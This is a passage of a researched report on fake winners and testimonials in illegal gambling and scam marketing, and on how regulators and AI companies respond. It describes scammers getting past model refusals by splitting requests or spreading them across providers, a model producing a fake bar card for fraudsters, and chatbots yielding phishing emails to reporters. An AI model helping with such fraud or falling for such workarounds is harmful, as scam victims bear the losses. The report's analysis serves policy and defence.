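| Action | April to December 2025 | Six months, reported in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cease-and-desist letters | 592 (66 a month) | 1,005 (168 a month) |
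| Web addresses reported | 327,964 (about 36,000 a month) | 7.8 million (1.3 million a month) |

The Commission sent about two and a half times as many letters a month in the later period, but reported about 36 times as many web addresses. One casino or affiliate can have thousands of pages, each with its own address, so the Commission did not necessarily find 36 times as many sites. By the time of Miller's speech, search engines had removed 62% of the addresses reported in 2025, and the Commission had forced 627 sites offline or made them block British visitors. People can still reach a page removed from Google through a tipster's link or a notification from a fake app.

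The Gambling Commission's *The promotion of unlicensed online gambling operators on social media* counts 5,263 reports about unlicensed online operators and illegal lotteries between January 2025 and April 2026. The Commission has less information about the people who promote these sites because its records have no category for influencers or affiliates. It estimated that picking out the relevant reports by hand would take more than 18 hours.

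The Gambling Commission has recently begun targeting illegal operators' money. *Gambling Commission Targets Illegal Operators' Funds* (2026) reports that the Commission referred more than £40 million in suspected criminal funds for freezing between January and early November. A referral is only a step towards a freeze, but freezing funds may hurt operators more than blocking their sites. The people behind FriendlyDealer could replace a blocked domain in minutes, whereas a casino that loses its payment accounts cannot easily collect deposits. The government has promised the Commission an extra £26 million over three years. In January 2026 Parliament was also considering a bill that would let the Commission obtain orders suspending internet addresses linked to illegal gambling.

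In his speech, Miller attacked Meta for carrying ads for casinos "not on Gamstop", Britain's self-exclusion scheme. Anyone can search Meta's public Ad Library for that phrase and see who is paying to advertise. "If we can find them then so can Meta," he said. Meta had suggested that the Commission use AI tools to find and report the ads, which Miller regarded as doing Meta's job with public money. A Meta spokesperson, quoted by The American Bazaar, encouraged the Commission to keep working with the company.

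Miller's test shows that Meta could catch ads that use an obvious phrase, but the same search would miss an ad with an invented winner and no such phrase. Regulators should also be careful about treating an empty search result as success, since Meta's staff once cleaned up the results of searches that Japanese regulators were using.

Miller also asked licensed firms to check whether their affiliates, web hosts and other suppliers work for illegal casinos, and to write penalties into their contracts. He said this was not a threat of regulatory action, so a firm that ignores the request breaks no rule. Seven European regulators, including Britain's, had made a similar appeal in November 2025. The Gambling Commission's *Regulators call for stronger measures against illegal online gambling* (2025) describes their shared concern about growing advertising by unauthorised operators.

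### Australia's blocks and warnings

Australia bans online casinos and advertising for them. Since November 2019, its communications regulator, ACMA, has asked internet providers to block illegal gambling sites and the affiliate sites that promote them. Providers had blocked more than 1,000 sites by early 2025. ACMA says more than 220 illegal services have left the Australian market since 2017, when it began to enforce tougher rules. These departures are better evidence of an effect than the number of blocked sites, because a blocked casino can reopen at a new address. However, ACMA cannot be sure that none of the 220 returned under another name.

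In 2025 ACMA warned influencers that they could face penalties of up to A$59,400 for promoting an illegal gambling service and up to A$2.475 million for helping people to reach one. A court could impose these penalties, but ACMA did not fine anyone as part of the warning.

The promotions continued. AdNews' *Australian influencers found advertising illegal offshore gambling sites* (2026) describes videos in which influencers film their usual entertainment and then cut briefly to themselves using a casino app. Rainbet, a cryptocurrency casino registered in Curaçao, appears often and allegedly pays influencers more than $50,000. Detection software has little to find in a few seconds of a real person using a real app, and viewers cannot tell whose money is being bet.

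### Brazil's demo accounts

Before Brazil had any licensed online casinos, influencers there promoted Fortune Tiger, a slot game that Brazilians call "the little tiger game". In 2024, police in the state of Alagoas investigated influencers who had shown their followers large wins. Police said the influencers had played on demo accounts. Their followers then opened real accounts and lost money.

Creators can film impressive wins on a slot demo without AI, even if the demo is not rigged. If a slot pays 100 times the stake once in every 1,000 spins on average, a creator playing 20 spins a minute will see that prize about once every 50 minutes and can post only that minute. If the casino also sets the demo to pay out more often, the creator can film a win whenever one is needed.

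Brazil's licensing system began on 1 January 2025. A five-year licence costs 30 million reais (more than $5 million), and operators must use a web address ending in .bet.br so customers can quickly recognise a legal site. The 2023 law behind the system, Law 14,790, bans ads that make unfounded claims about the chance of winning. Ads also may not present betting as a source of income, an alternative to work or a solution to financial problems, or use celebrities to suggest that gambling leads to success. Companies that carry ads, including social media platforms, must remove illegal ones when the finance ministry tells them to. An influencer who presents a demo win as real would probably break the ban on unfounded claims.

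The Brazilian ministry reported that it had blocked more than 15,000 illegal betting pages between October 2024 and June 2025, many times more than Australia had blocked in over five years. These figures are a poor guide to which country does better, because Brazil's illegal market was enormous when licensing began and the two countries count differently.

Action against influencers has been harder to complete. A Senate inquiry spent months questioning them and others in the industry. In June 2025 its rapporteur proposed charges against 16 people, including well-known influencers, but the committee rejected her report by four votes to three. A few weeks earlier, the Senate had voted for a bill that would keep influencers and active athletes out of betting ads, but it still needed the lower house's approval.

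Promoters elsewhere also play with money that is not theirs. *Social media influencers steer millions of Europeans to unlicensed gambling websites* (Peigné, Maggiore and colleagues, 2026) quotes a former affiliate called Greg, who says that casinos gave him a balance to play with on camera. "Streamers are just good actors," he said. One affiliate programme offers its partners "non-withdrawable playing funds" to improve their streams. Greg's contract paid him €100 for each player who signed up, plus 40% of that player's losses. A balance he cannot withdraw serves him as well as a demo, because he can bet large amounts without fear while viewers think he is taking a real risk.

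### India's ban and the ads that came before it

India has gone further than the other three countries. In August 2025 its parliament passed the Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act, which bans online games played for money, including games of skill. Operators had relied for years on the distinction between skill and chance. Offering such a game can bring up to three years in prison and a fine of 10 million rupees (over $100,000), and advertising one can bring up to two years and a fine of 5 million rupees. The Act does not punish players.

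Large Indian companies obeyed quickly. Dream11, the biggest fantasy sports firm, stopped its paid contests within days. Offshore casinos were already ignoring Indian law, and the government had issued more than 1,500 orders to block gambling sites and apps between 2022 and June 2025. In November 2025 the agency that investigates money laundering seized about 111 million rupees in assets from two former cricketers over their promotion of the offshore bookmaker 1xBet. The case concerned real endorsements and did not involve AI.

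The best evidence on how betting apps recruit Indians comes from just before the ban. For *Quantifying the Illicit Ecosystem of Betting Apps in India* (2026), Vaidya and Garimella searched Meta's Ad Library for betting terms in mid-2025 and downloaded the pictures and videos from 23,620 ads, some dating back to 2023. One researcher sorted the ads by hand and judged 10,526 relevant. For comparison, they used the AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort ordinary Instagram posts found through ten betting hashtags.

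| What the material contained | Paid Meta ads (10,526) | Instagram posts (2,607) |
|---|---|---|
| A promise of easy money | 99.4% | 79.3% |
| Social proof or testimonials | 59.1% | 7.8% |
| A manipulated success story | 1.9% | 11.4% |
| A celebrity endorsement | 1.6% | 9.9% |
| AI-made media | 14.8% | 4.4% |

About 6,200 of the ads used social proof, and roughly 1,560 contained AI-made media. The sports betting ads often showed winning slips, and the casino ads showed slot machine wins and large balances. The researchers recorded what each ad showed but did not check whether anyone had won the money, so the 59.1% does not measure how many winners were fake.

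The AI figure needs similar care. The paper's examples are deepfakes, such as the cricketer Virat Kohli promoting a game called Aviator and the businessman Mukesh Ambani beneath a fabricated news banner. Only 1.6% of the ads carried the label for celebrity endorsement, so at least 89% of the AI-made ads did not. Those ads may have shown unknown people, or the researcher may have labelled some deepfakes "misleading or deceptive" instead. The researcher also judged by eye whether ads were AI-made, which is unreliable. The figure for Instagram may be lower partly because the researchers downloaded only still images there, so they could not have found AI-made videos.

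Meta forbids all gambling ads in India, but more than 10,000 had got through. Over 60% of the ads the researchers kept from their search ran for only one to three days. Many told people to move to Telegram for betting tips or to install an app. A fifth of the relevant ads promoted trading or cryptocurrency, often by promising an automatic trading bot, which puts the same campaign partly outside a gambling regulator's remit.

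Vaidya and Garimella also collected 329,501 one-star reviews of 58 apps promoted in the ads and posts. The largest group, 28.9%, was about financial loss and scams. They chose one-star reviews to study complaints, so this share does not show how often customers lose money or cannot withdraw it. Some of the complaints they quote are about buying virtual chips, which suggests that a few of the apps may never have offered cash prizes.

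Their figures can serve as a baseline for measuring the ban's effect. If the same search found fewer ads now, that would be encouraging but not conclusive, because the researchers found that promoters also disguise betting as sports news, memes and fan pages. A new search would have to count those too.

### Whether tighter rules help unlicensed casinos

Licensed operators say that every new limit on their advertising sends customers to rivals who ignore the limits. They reason that people who want to bet will see gambling ads anyway, and if the lawful ads disappear, the remaining ones will come from illegal sites. Entain used its study of AI personas to press for action against unlicensed rivals. An opinion article from SBC News (2026) accepts that the volume of licensed advertising is a fair concern but calls unlicensed operators' social media marketing a much larger danger.

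How far this is true depends on why people use illegal sites. According to Miller, the Commission's research found that people who have excluded themselves from licensed gambling are a major part of the audience. Licensed firms must turn them away, so licensed advertising could not win them back. Others want better offers or the chance to use cryptocurrency, and some arrive by accident. The operators' argument is strongest for this last group, who might have clicked on a lawful ad if they had seen one first.

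The trend is also uncertain. South West Londoner's *Major government taskforce launched to tackle illegal gambling* reports a forecast that unregulated firms will soon account for half of Britain's gambling ad spending. The Commission's head of data innovation, Tim Livesley, said its data showed no clear rise in illegal gambling, though he wanted more work done. Halvorsen cites new research that puts the use of illegal sites at 1%. If ad spending has grown without a clear rise in use, either the ads work poorly or the Commission cannot yet measure their effect.

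Campaigners reply that affiliates of licensed firms use the same techniques. For example, an affiliate for a licensed casino created William. *ASA Rules Against Affiliate Ad On Self-Exclusion Search* (2026) reports an October ruling against a betting affiliate whose paid ad appeared when people searched for "self exclusion bookies". Some of those people were presumably trying to stop gambling, which makes the ad similar to the "not on Gamstop" ads that Miller condemned.

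Large firms also disguise their own promotion. *Betting on Social Media* (Rossi, Wheaton and colleagues, 2024) examined everything four licensed American betting brands posted in one week. Of 1,353 unpaid posts, 58% were not clearly recognisable as advertising and 75% had no safer gambling message. All 310 paid ads had one, so the firms followed their industry's voluntary code in paid ads but mostly ignored it in unpaid posts. The study did not look for invented winners, and it covered brands rather than affiliates. Its results support the campaigners' complaint about hidden advertising but cannot show that licensed firms fabricate customers as often as unlicensed ones.

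In September 2026 a House of Lords committee largely sided with the campaigners. *Gambling Harm* (House of Lords Liaison Committee, 2026) follows up a 2020 inquiry, and *House of Lords committee urges near-total ban on gambling advertising* (Evans, 2026) reports that the committee also wants the Commission to replace the ASA as the main regulator of gambling ads. This would put the ads under a body that can impose fines and remove licences, but it would give the Commission no new power over a casino in Curaçao.

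A narrower rule might avoid much of the dispute. It would let licensed firms advertise their names, odds and offers but not show customers winning, so they would stay visible to people looking for a lawful site. An ad showing a stranger celebrating a jackpot would then be a sign that the casino was unlicensed or that its affiliate was breaking the rules. This would protect only viewers who knew about the rule, and illegal operators could respond by dropping the winners and copying licensed firms' plainer ads.

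## What AI companies can do to limit fake testimonials

A casino in Curaçao or a scam compound in Cambodia can ignore regulators such as the Gambling Commission and the SEC, but it may still rely on an account with an AI company, which can close the account without a court order. AI companies also set the rules for their products, train their models to refuse some requests, and can mark the images and videos those models make. The effect of these measures depends on what a company can see, which is usually the request for text or a picture but not what the customer does with the result.

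### What the companies forbid

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, all ban fraud but differ on invented customers and betting. OpenAI's general rules do not mention reviews. Its *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), which covers a version of ChatGPT that can act on websites for its user, does mention them.

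| Company | Fraud | Invented customers | Gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" | "generating false reviews or testimonials" (ChatGPT agent guidance) | "real money gambling" |
| Google | "Frauds, scams, or other deceptive actions" | Not named | Not named |
| Anthropic | "fraudulent activities, schemes, scams, extortion" | "fake reviews" | Not named |

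The gaps matter less than they seem to, because Google's general ban on deception covers a made-up customer who praises a trading platform. Google also forbids users to deceive people by claiming that a human alone created something its models made. Anthropic's more detailed policy bans fake personas that mislead people about "how widely a view is held", which is close to a definition of fabricated social proof. It also bans networks of websites that pose as independent sources confirming the same claims, as OPCOPRO's five sites did.

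The companies differ mainly on gambling. OpenAI lists "real money gambling" among the uses it does not allow, without defining it. The phrase could cover only placing bets or running a casino through OpenAI's services, or it could also stop a licensed bookmaker from drafting an honest ad. Anthropic says its rules do not categorically exclude any industry, though an illegal casino would still break its ban on illegal activity. OpenAI's *Commerce policies* (2026) separately keep online casinos and sportsbooks out of ChatGPT's shopping features, which affects where casinos can be listed but not who writes their ads.

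A gambling ban is easier to enforce than a fraud ban because a model can usually recognize a request about a casino, but it cannot verify that the customer in a testimonial exists.

### Why refusals catch so little

A designer building a website for a new trading app might ask an AI model for three short customer quotes to fill the page until real ones arrive, and for a picture of an account screen with a large balance. A fraudster can ask for the same things and publish them as real, and nothing in the request would show the difference. A model that refused such requests would mostly turn away designers, novelists and people who train bank staff to recognise fraud.

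OpenAI uses the term "gray zone" for requests that could be either innocent or harmful, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website. It says that these requests make up a meaningful share of the harmful activity it finds. Translation is among the most innocent-looking of them, and it is also what scammers ask for most often.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, very likely run from Cambodia, that advertised to young men in Indonesia. Men who answered the ads ended up on a platform with a running feed of AI-generated announcements congratulating fictitious clients on completing "missions", unlocking bonuses and winning prizes. A "mentor" then pressed the men to pay for missions of their own. An honest games company might ask an AI model for the same congratulations, so the request alone may not reveal the scam.

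Models also sometimes fail to refuse requests that are more clearly suspicious. Another Cambodian group posed as lawyers who recover money for fraud victims, and OpenAI found that its models had made the group a fake membership card for the New York State Bar Association. The network around Poipet obtained forged passports. These requests can have a lawful purpose, such as making a film prop, but far fewer people have a lawful reason to request a fake passport than a sample customer quote.

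Most published tests of whether chatbots refuse harmful requests have concerned other crimes. In 2025 Reuters asked six leading chatbots for help with a simulated phishing campaign against older people. Some refused at first, but the reporters got enough usable emails to run a trial with 108 older volunteers, about 11% of whom clicked on a link. In a review of hacking groups that year, OpenAI said its models had consistently refused openly malicious requests. The hackers instead asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably put them together elsewhere. Someone who wants a fake testimonial does not need to split up the request this way, because the whole testimonial already looks harmless.

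The 2026 evidence on fake documents comes from studies that were mostly about something else. Yang and colleagues, Ren and colleagues, and FVH-Bench all used AI tools to produce false documents or screens for their tests. These studies show that current tools will produce such material at least some of the time. They are weaker evidence of how the tools respond to actual criminals, whose other requests might reveal what they are doing.

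A determined group may go ahead even if a model refuses to help. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The same user later had it edit status reports, which suggested to OpenAI that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

A model can also give part of what someone asks for. When ChatGPT was asked to propose a system for monitoring critics on social media, it offered general advice on storing data but none on collecting it, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). For testimonials, a model could name every invented customer "Sample Customer" and print "demo" across every invented account screen. A designer making a mockup would lose nothing, since she already planned to replace the placeholders. A fraudster could delete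 the label from a quote in seconds but would have to edit the picture to remove it from an account screen. No company appears to have published a trial of this, and it would do more against careless scammers than against skilled ones.

### What happens after a ban

A single request for a customer quote reveals little, so OpenAI says it looks for patterns of behaviour. An account is much easier to judge when its user writes biographies for six investment experts, pastes in messages from worried strangers and asks for replies in an expert's voice.

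Anthropic (2026) banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, or nearly 7,900 a day. That total covers every kind of violation, so it doesn't show how many of the accounts belonged to scammers. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page about enforcement, describes a gentler process in which users first receive a notice after a confirmed violation and can face further consequences if they repeat it.

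The companies' threat reports are more informative about how scammers work than about how many there are. OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks of all kinds between February 2024 and October 2025. It found that scammers mostly fitted AI into existing methods, so a ban takes away their help with translation and copywriting but leaves them their phone numbers, websites and bank accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers the nine months to August 2026 and describes a network of fake dating apps built to defraud their users. Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable or new, so they are not a sample of ordinary misuse. Anthropic (2025) included a romance scam bot and services that supply synthetic identities.

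OpenAI says that large scam centres very often respond to disruption by changing some of their habits and trying to start again. How much a ban disrupts them then depends on how quickly the company catches the new accounts. For example, if a crew needs two days to set up new accounts after each ban and those accounts last 30 days, it is without AI for about 6% of the time. If the accounts last only three days, it is without AI for 40% of the time. A crew that keeps spare accounts ready loses almost no access in either case. Counts of banned accounts would be more informative if companies also published how long the accounts had been active.

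Checking who opens an account would not be enough, because criminals can use someone else's. In one hacking case, Anthropic found that intruders had stolen a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Scammers with a stolen key would look like a legitimate business until the AI company noticed something suspicious in their requests.

Intermediaries raise a similar problem. The people behind the fake football fans in the Bet Bot operation reached OpenAI's models through a startup. Since November 2026, OpenAI has required prior approval for services that give others direct access to its models. A firm does not need approval just for building the models into its own application, so a startup that sold automated replies might not need approval.

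Bans may do the most good through the information they produce, which OpenAI shared in the Poipet case. The staff of the fake dating agency documented their work more than most criminals do. They had ChatGPT write status reports on each victim, listing the employees assigned to him and a "kill" value, their estimate of how much they could take from him at the end. From these messages, OpenAI judged that the agency may have been dealing with hundreds of men at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, though it could not verify either figure. A bank or the police could have used the same records to warn the men. OpenAI describes working with other companies and the authorities, but does not report whether anyone contacted the victims.

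### Three scam checks for every scam

OpenAI also presents ChatGPT as protection against scams. In October 2025 it estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers used it to run them. The OpenAI newsletter *Scam-Spotting and Stopping* attributes the estimate to Jack Stubbs, a threat investigator at the company, and adds that scam checks account for about 15 million messages a month.

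The estimate is OpenAI's own and can include only the misuse it detects. Scam use is harder to detect than protective use, because someone who asks whether a text message is a scam reveals their purpose, while a scammer who asks for a translation does not. OpenAI will therefore tend to miss more scam use, which makes the ratio look better than it is. OpenAI has also described the ratio in different ways. In the newsletter, it is three people protecting themselves for each attempt at misuse, while in OpenAI's *Event Recap*, an account of a talk by Stubbs, it is a ratio of interactions.

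If the comparison is between messages, 15 million checks a month would imply at least 5 million messages to ChatGPT from scammers. Even if both counts were exact, the checks would not offset the scammers' messages, because a check protects one person from one scam, and only if the answer is right and they act on it, while a script translated once can go to thousands of phones. OpenAI says it saw ChatGPT correctly identify each of the scams in its report, but gives no figure for how often ChatGPT wrongly reassured someone.

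Stubbs believes that giving everyone a reliable scam checker would "do far more to prevent harm" than bans could (OpenAI). He may be right, since a checker can help against scams made with any AI tool or without AI. But people only use a checker if they are already suspicious, and fake winners are meant to remove suspicion. A victim who has spent a month watching 90 friendly investors appear to get rich may see no need to check. The Ontario browser labels avoided this problem because they appeared automatically.

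In a September 2025 poll of 1,034 American adults cited by OpenAI, 36% had used AI to help spot a scam, but only 16% of older people had. OpenAI has started a programme with AARP to teach older Americans to use AI this way. An AI checker would also be of limited use against a convincing screenshot of a win, because it cannot verify whether anyone placed the bet.

### Which models mark their output

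Google watermarks its models' images and videos with SynthID, and OpenAI began watermarking in 2026. OpenAI has also attached Content Credentials to its generated images since 2024. It put a visible moving mark on Sora 2 videos when it launched that model in 2025.

Written testimonials are harder to mark. Google has watermarked text from its Gemini chatbot since 2024 by slightly shifting the model's choice of words. A program can recognise the pattern in a long answer, but a three-sentence review has too few words for this to work, and translating or rewriting the review weakens the pattern further.

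A fake trading platform can avoid the marks that AI companies put on generated media. If a scammer asks a model to write code for an account page, the scammer's own browser draws the page, so a screenshot of it contains no AI-generated pixels to mark. Marking therefore works better on invented faces and voices than on invented account balances.

A mark also protects people only if someone looks for it. California's AI Transparency Act partly addresses this by requiring large AI providers to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio and to offer the public a free tool for detecting them. Legislators moved its start date to 2 August 2026. The Act does not cover text, and ordinary users must run the check themselves, so they must already have doubts about a video.

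### Firms that make AI presenters

Avatar firms' products generate something much closer to a fake testimonial than a general chatbot does. HeyGen and Synthesia let a customer type a script and receive a video of a realistic avatar reading it. The avatar may be a stock one, usually based on an actor who has licensed their appearance, or a copy of someone the customer supplies.

Both firms require a person to record their consent before making a copy of them. This is a serious obstacle to a deepfake of Martin Lewis, because he would have to appear on camera and agree. However, when the American organisation Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products in 2025, it found that four asked customers for little more than a ticked box saying they had the right to copy the voice.

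Consent checks don't stop invented customers, however. The actor behind a stock avatar has agreed to the use of his face, so the avatar isn't impersonating him when it claims to have turned £5 into £2,000. Only a check of the script could catch the false claim. HeyGen and Synthesia both use software and human moderators to look for prohibited content, but reviewers have the same difficulty as chatbots, because a false story about a win can be politely worded. In 2023 the research firm Graphika found pro-Chinese propaganda videos that had passed Synthesia's checks, in which the company's avatars appeared as presenters on an invented news channel, Wolf News.

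Avatar firms have two advantages over the makers of general models. They know that a face will speak the words, and their customers are often businesses that pay by invoice or card. A script in which a stock avatar says "I won" or "my account grew" is more suspicious than the same sentence in a chatbot conversation. A firm could hold such scripts until the advertiser showed that a real customer had said the words, evidence that British advertisers must already keep for any testimonial. It could also ask for a gambling or investment licence number. An honest advertiser would have both to hand. A firm that did this alone would lose some sales to less careful rivals, so firms are more likely to make these checks if the law requires all of them to.

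### Beyond any one company's reach

An open-weight model runs on the user's own computer, so its maker cannot see requests, close accounts or make anyone keep a watermark. According to OpenAI, Chinese officials' strategy for covert online operations emphasises Chinese open-weight models that they run themselves. Even so, the two Chinese networks in the same report used ChatGPT from a country where OpenAI does not allow access.

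Many ordinary criminals also seem to prefer commercial services. Security Affairs' *Google*, a report on the company's research into criminal forums, explains that most criminals cannot build their own models and rely on services such as Gemini. One product, Xanthorox, was marketed as a private AI made for crime but was a set of commercial and open-source tools. Commercial companies can therefore still restrict scammers to some extent, though this ability could weaken as models that run on a home computer improve.

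Using several companies' models also makes a group harder to catch. OpenAI found a Russian operation using ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for another company's video generator. In a testimonial scheme, one company might be asked for a cheerful script, another for a middle-aged man in a kitchen, and a third for a Manchester accent. Each request would look harmless on its own. Companies can connect the requests only by sharing what they find, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they worked out that they had separately banned the same influence operation.

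Some of the most convincing fakes involve no AI company, so they would work just as well even if AI companies caught every fraudster using their products. Polymarket's creators bet on dummy websites, Brazilian influencers played demo slots, and the FriendlyDealer kit could show the same reviews for twenty different casinos.

### Duties on AI companies, or money for ads and payments

The first argument for legal duties on AI companies is that they can read evidence of fraud that other companies cannot. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that it cannot read them, and a bank sees only a transfer between two accounts. An AI company that translates a scammer's chats has both sides of the conversation in plain text, often before the victim has paid. A duty to pass on evidence of an ongoing fraud within a day or two would make use of this access without requiring a model to guess the purpose of every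 customer quote. It would also apply wherever the scammer was located, and it would bind the companies with the weakest voluntary rules.

American regulators have moved the other way, with the FTC withdrawing its order against the writing tool Rytr. Caution is warranted because companies can find scams in private conversations only by monitoring those conversations, most of which belong to people who have done nothing wrong. Strict duties could also drive scammers to models on their own computers. This would barely hinder them, but investigators would lose the status reports and the victims' names.

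The case for spending on blocking scam ads and payments instead is that this can stop the transaction entirely, while taking AI away only makes the scam less effective. Without the AI versions, participants in the Ontario experiment would still have put about four-fifths as much money into scams, although real scammers also use AI to reach more people.

OpenAI's own evidence suggests that distribution matters more than the AI-generated text. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI found that some AI-generated posts had tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch had almost none, and concluded that the popularity of the accounts posting them probably made most of the difference. Targeted social media ads also seem to have been a main reason for the fake dating agency's success. Its staff could have replaced the chatbot with a written script, but would have struggled to find Indonesian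 men who liked golf and yachts without an advertising system that sorts people by interest.

AI companies already have a financial reason to close scammers' accounts, because a scammer's subscription brings in little money and exposure in the news could cost them far more. Meta, by contrast, earns more when a scammer advertises more. Legal pressure is therefore more necessary for companies that sell ads than for companies that sell chatbots.

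Google both develops generative AI and sells advertising. In June 2026, its *Our latest fraud and scams advisory* listed measures against cryptocurrency investment scams: rules against unrealistic promises of returns, ad rejections, advertiser suspensions, and software that looks for new scam patterns. It did not mention stopping Gemini from writing such promises.

Controls on ads and payments also have gaps. Verifying advertisers in one country, as Taiwan does, can push scam ads into others. Ad checks do not cover private chat groups, and banks cannot reverse cryptocurrency payments. The fake lawyers who promised to recover stolen money asked for cryptocurrency and used ChatGPT most often to translate messages to and from their victims (OpenAI). In such cases, the AI company may be the only business able to see the fraud before the victim pays.
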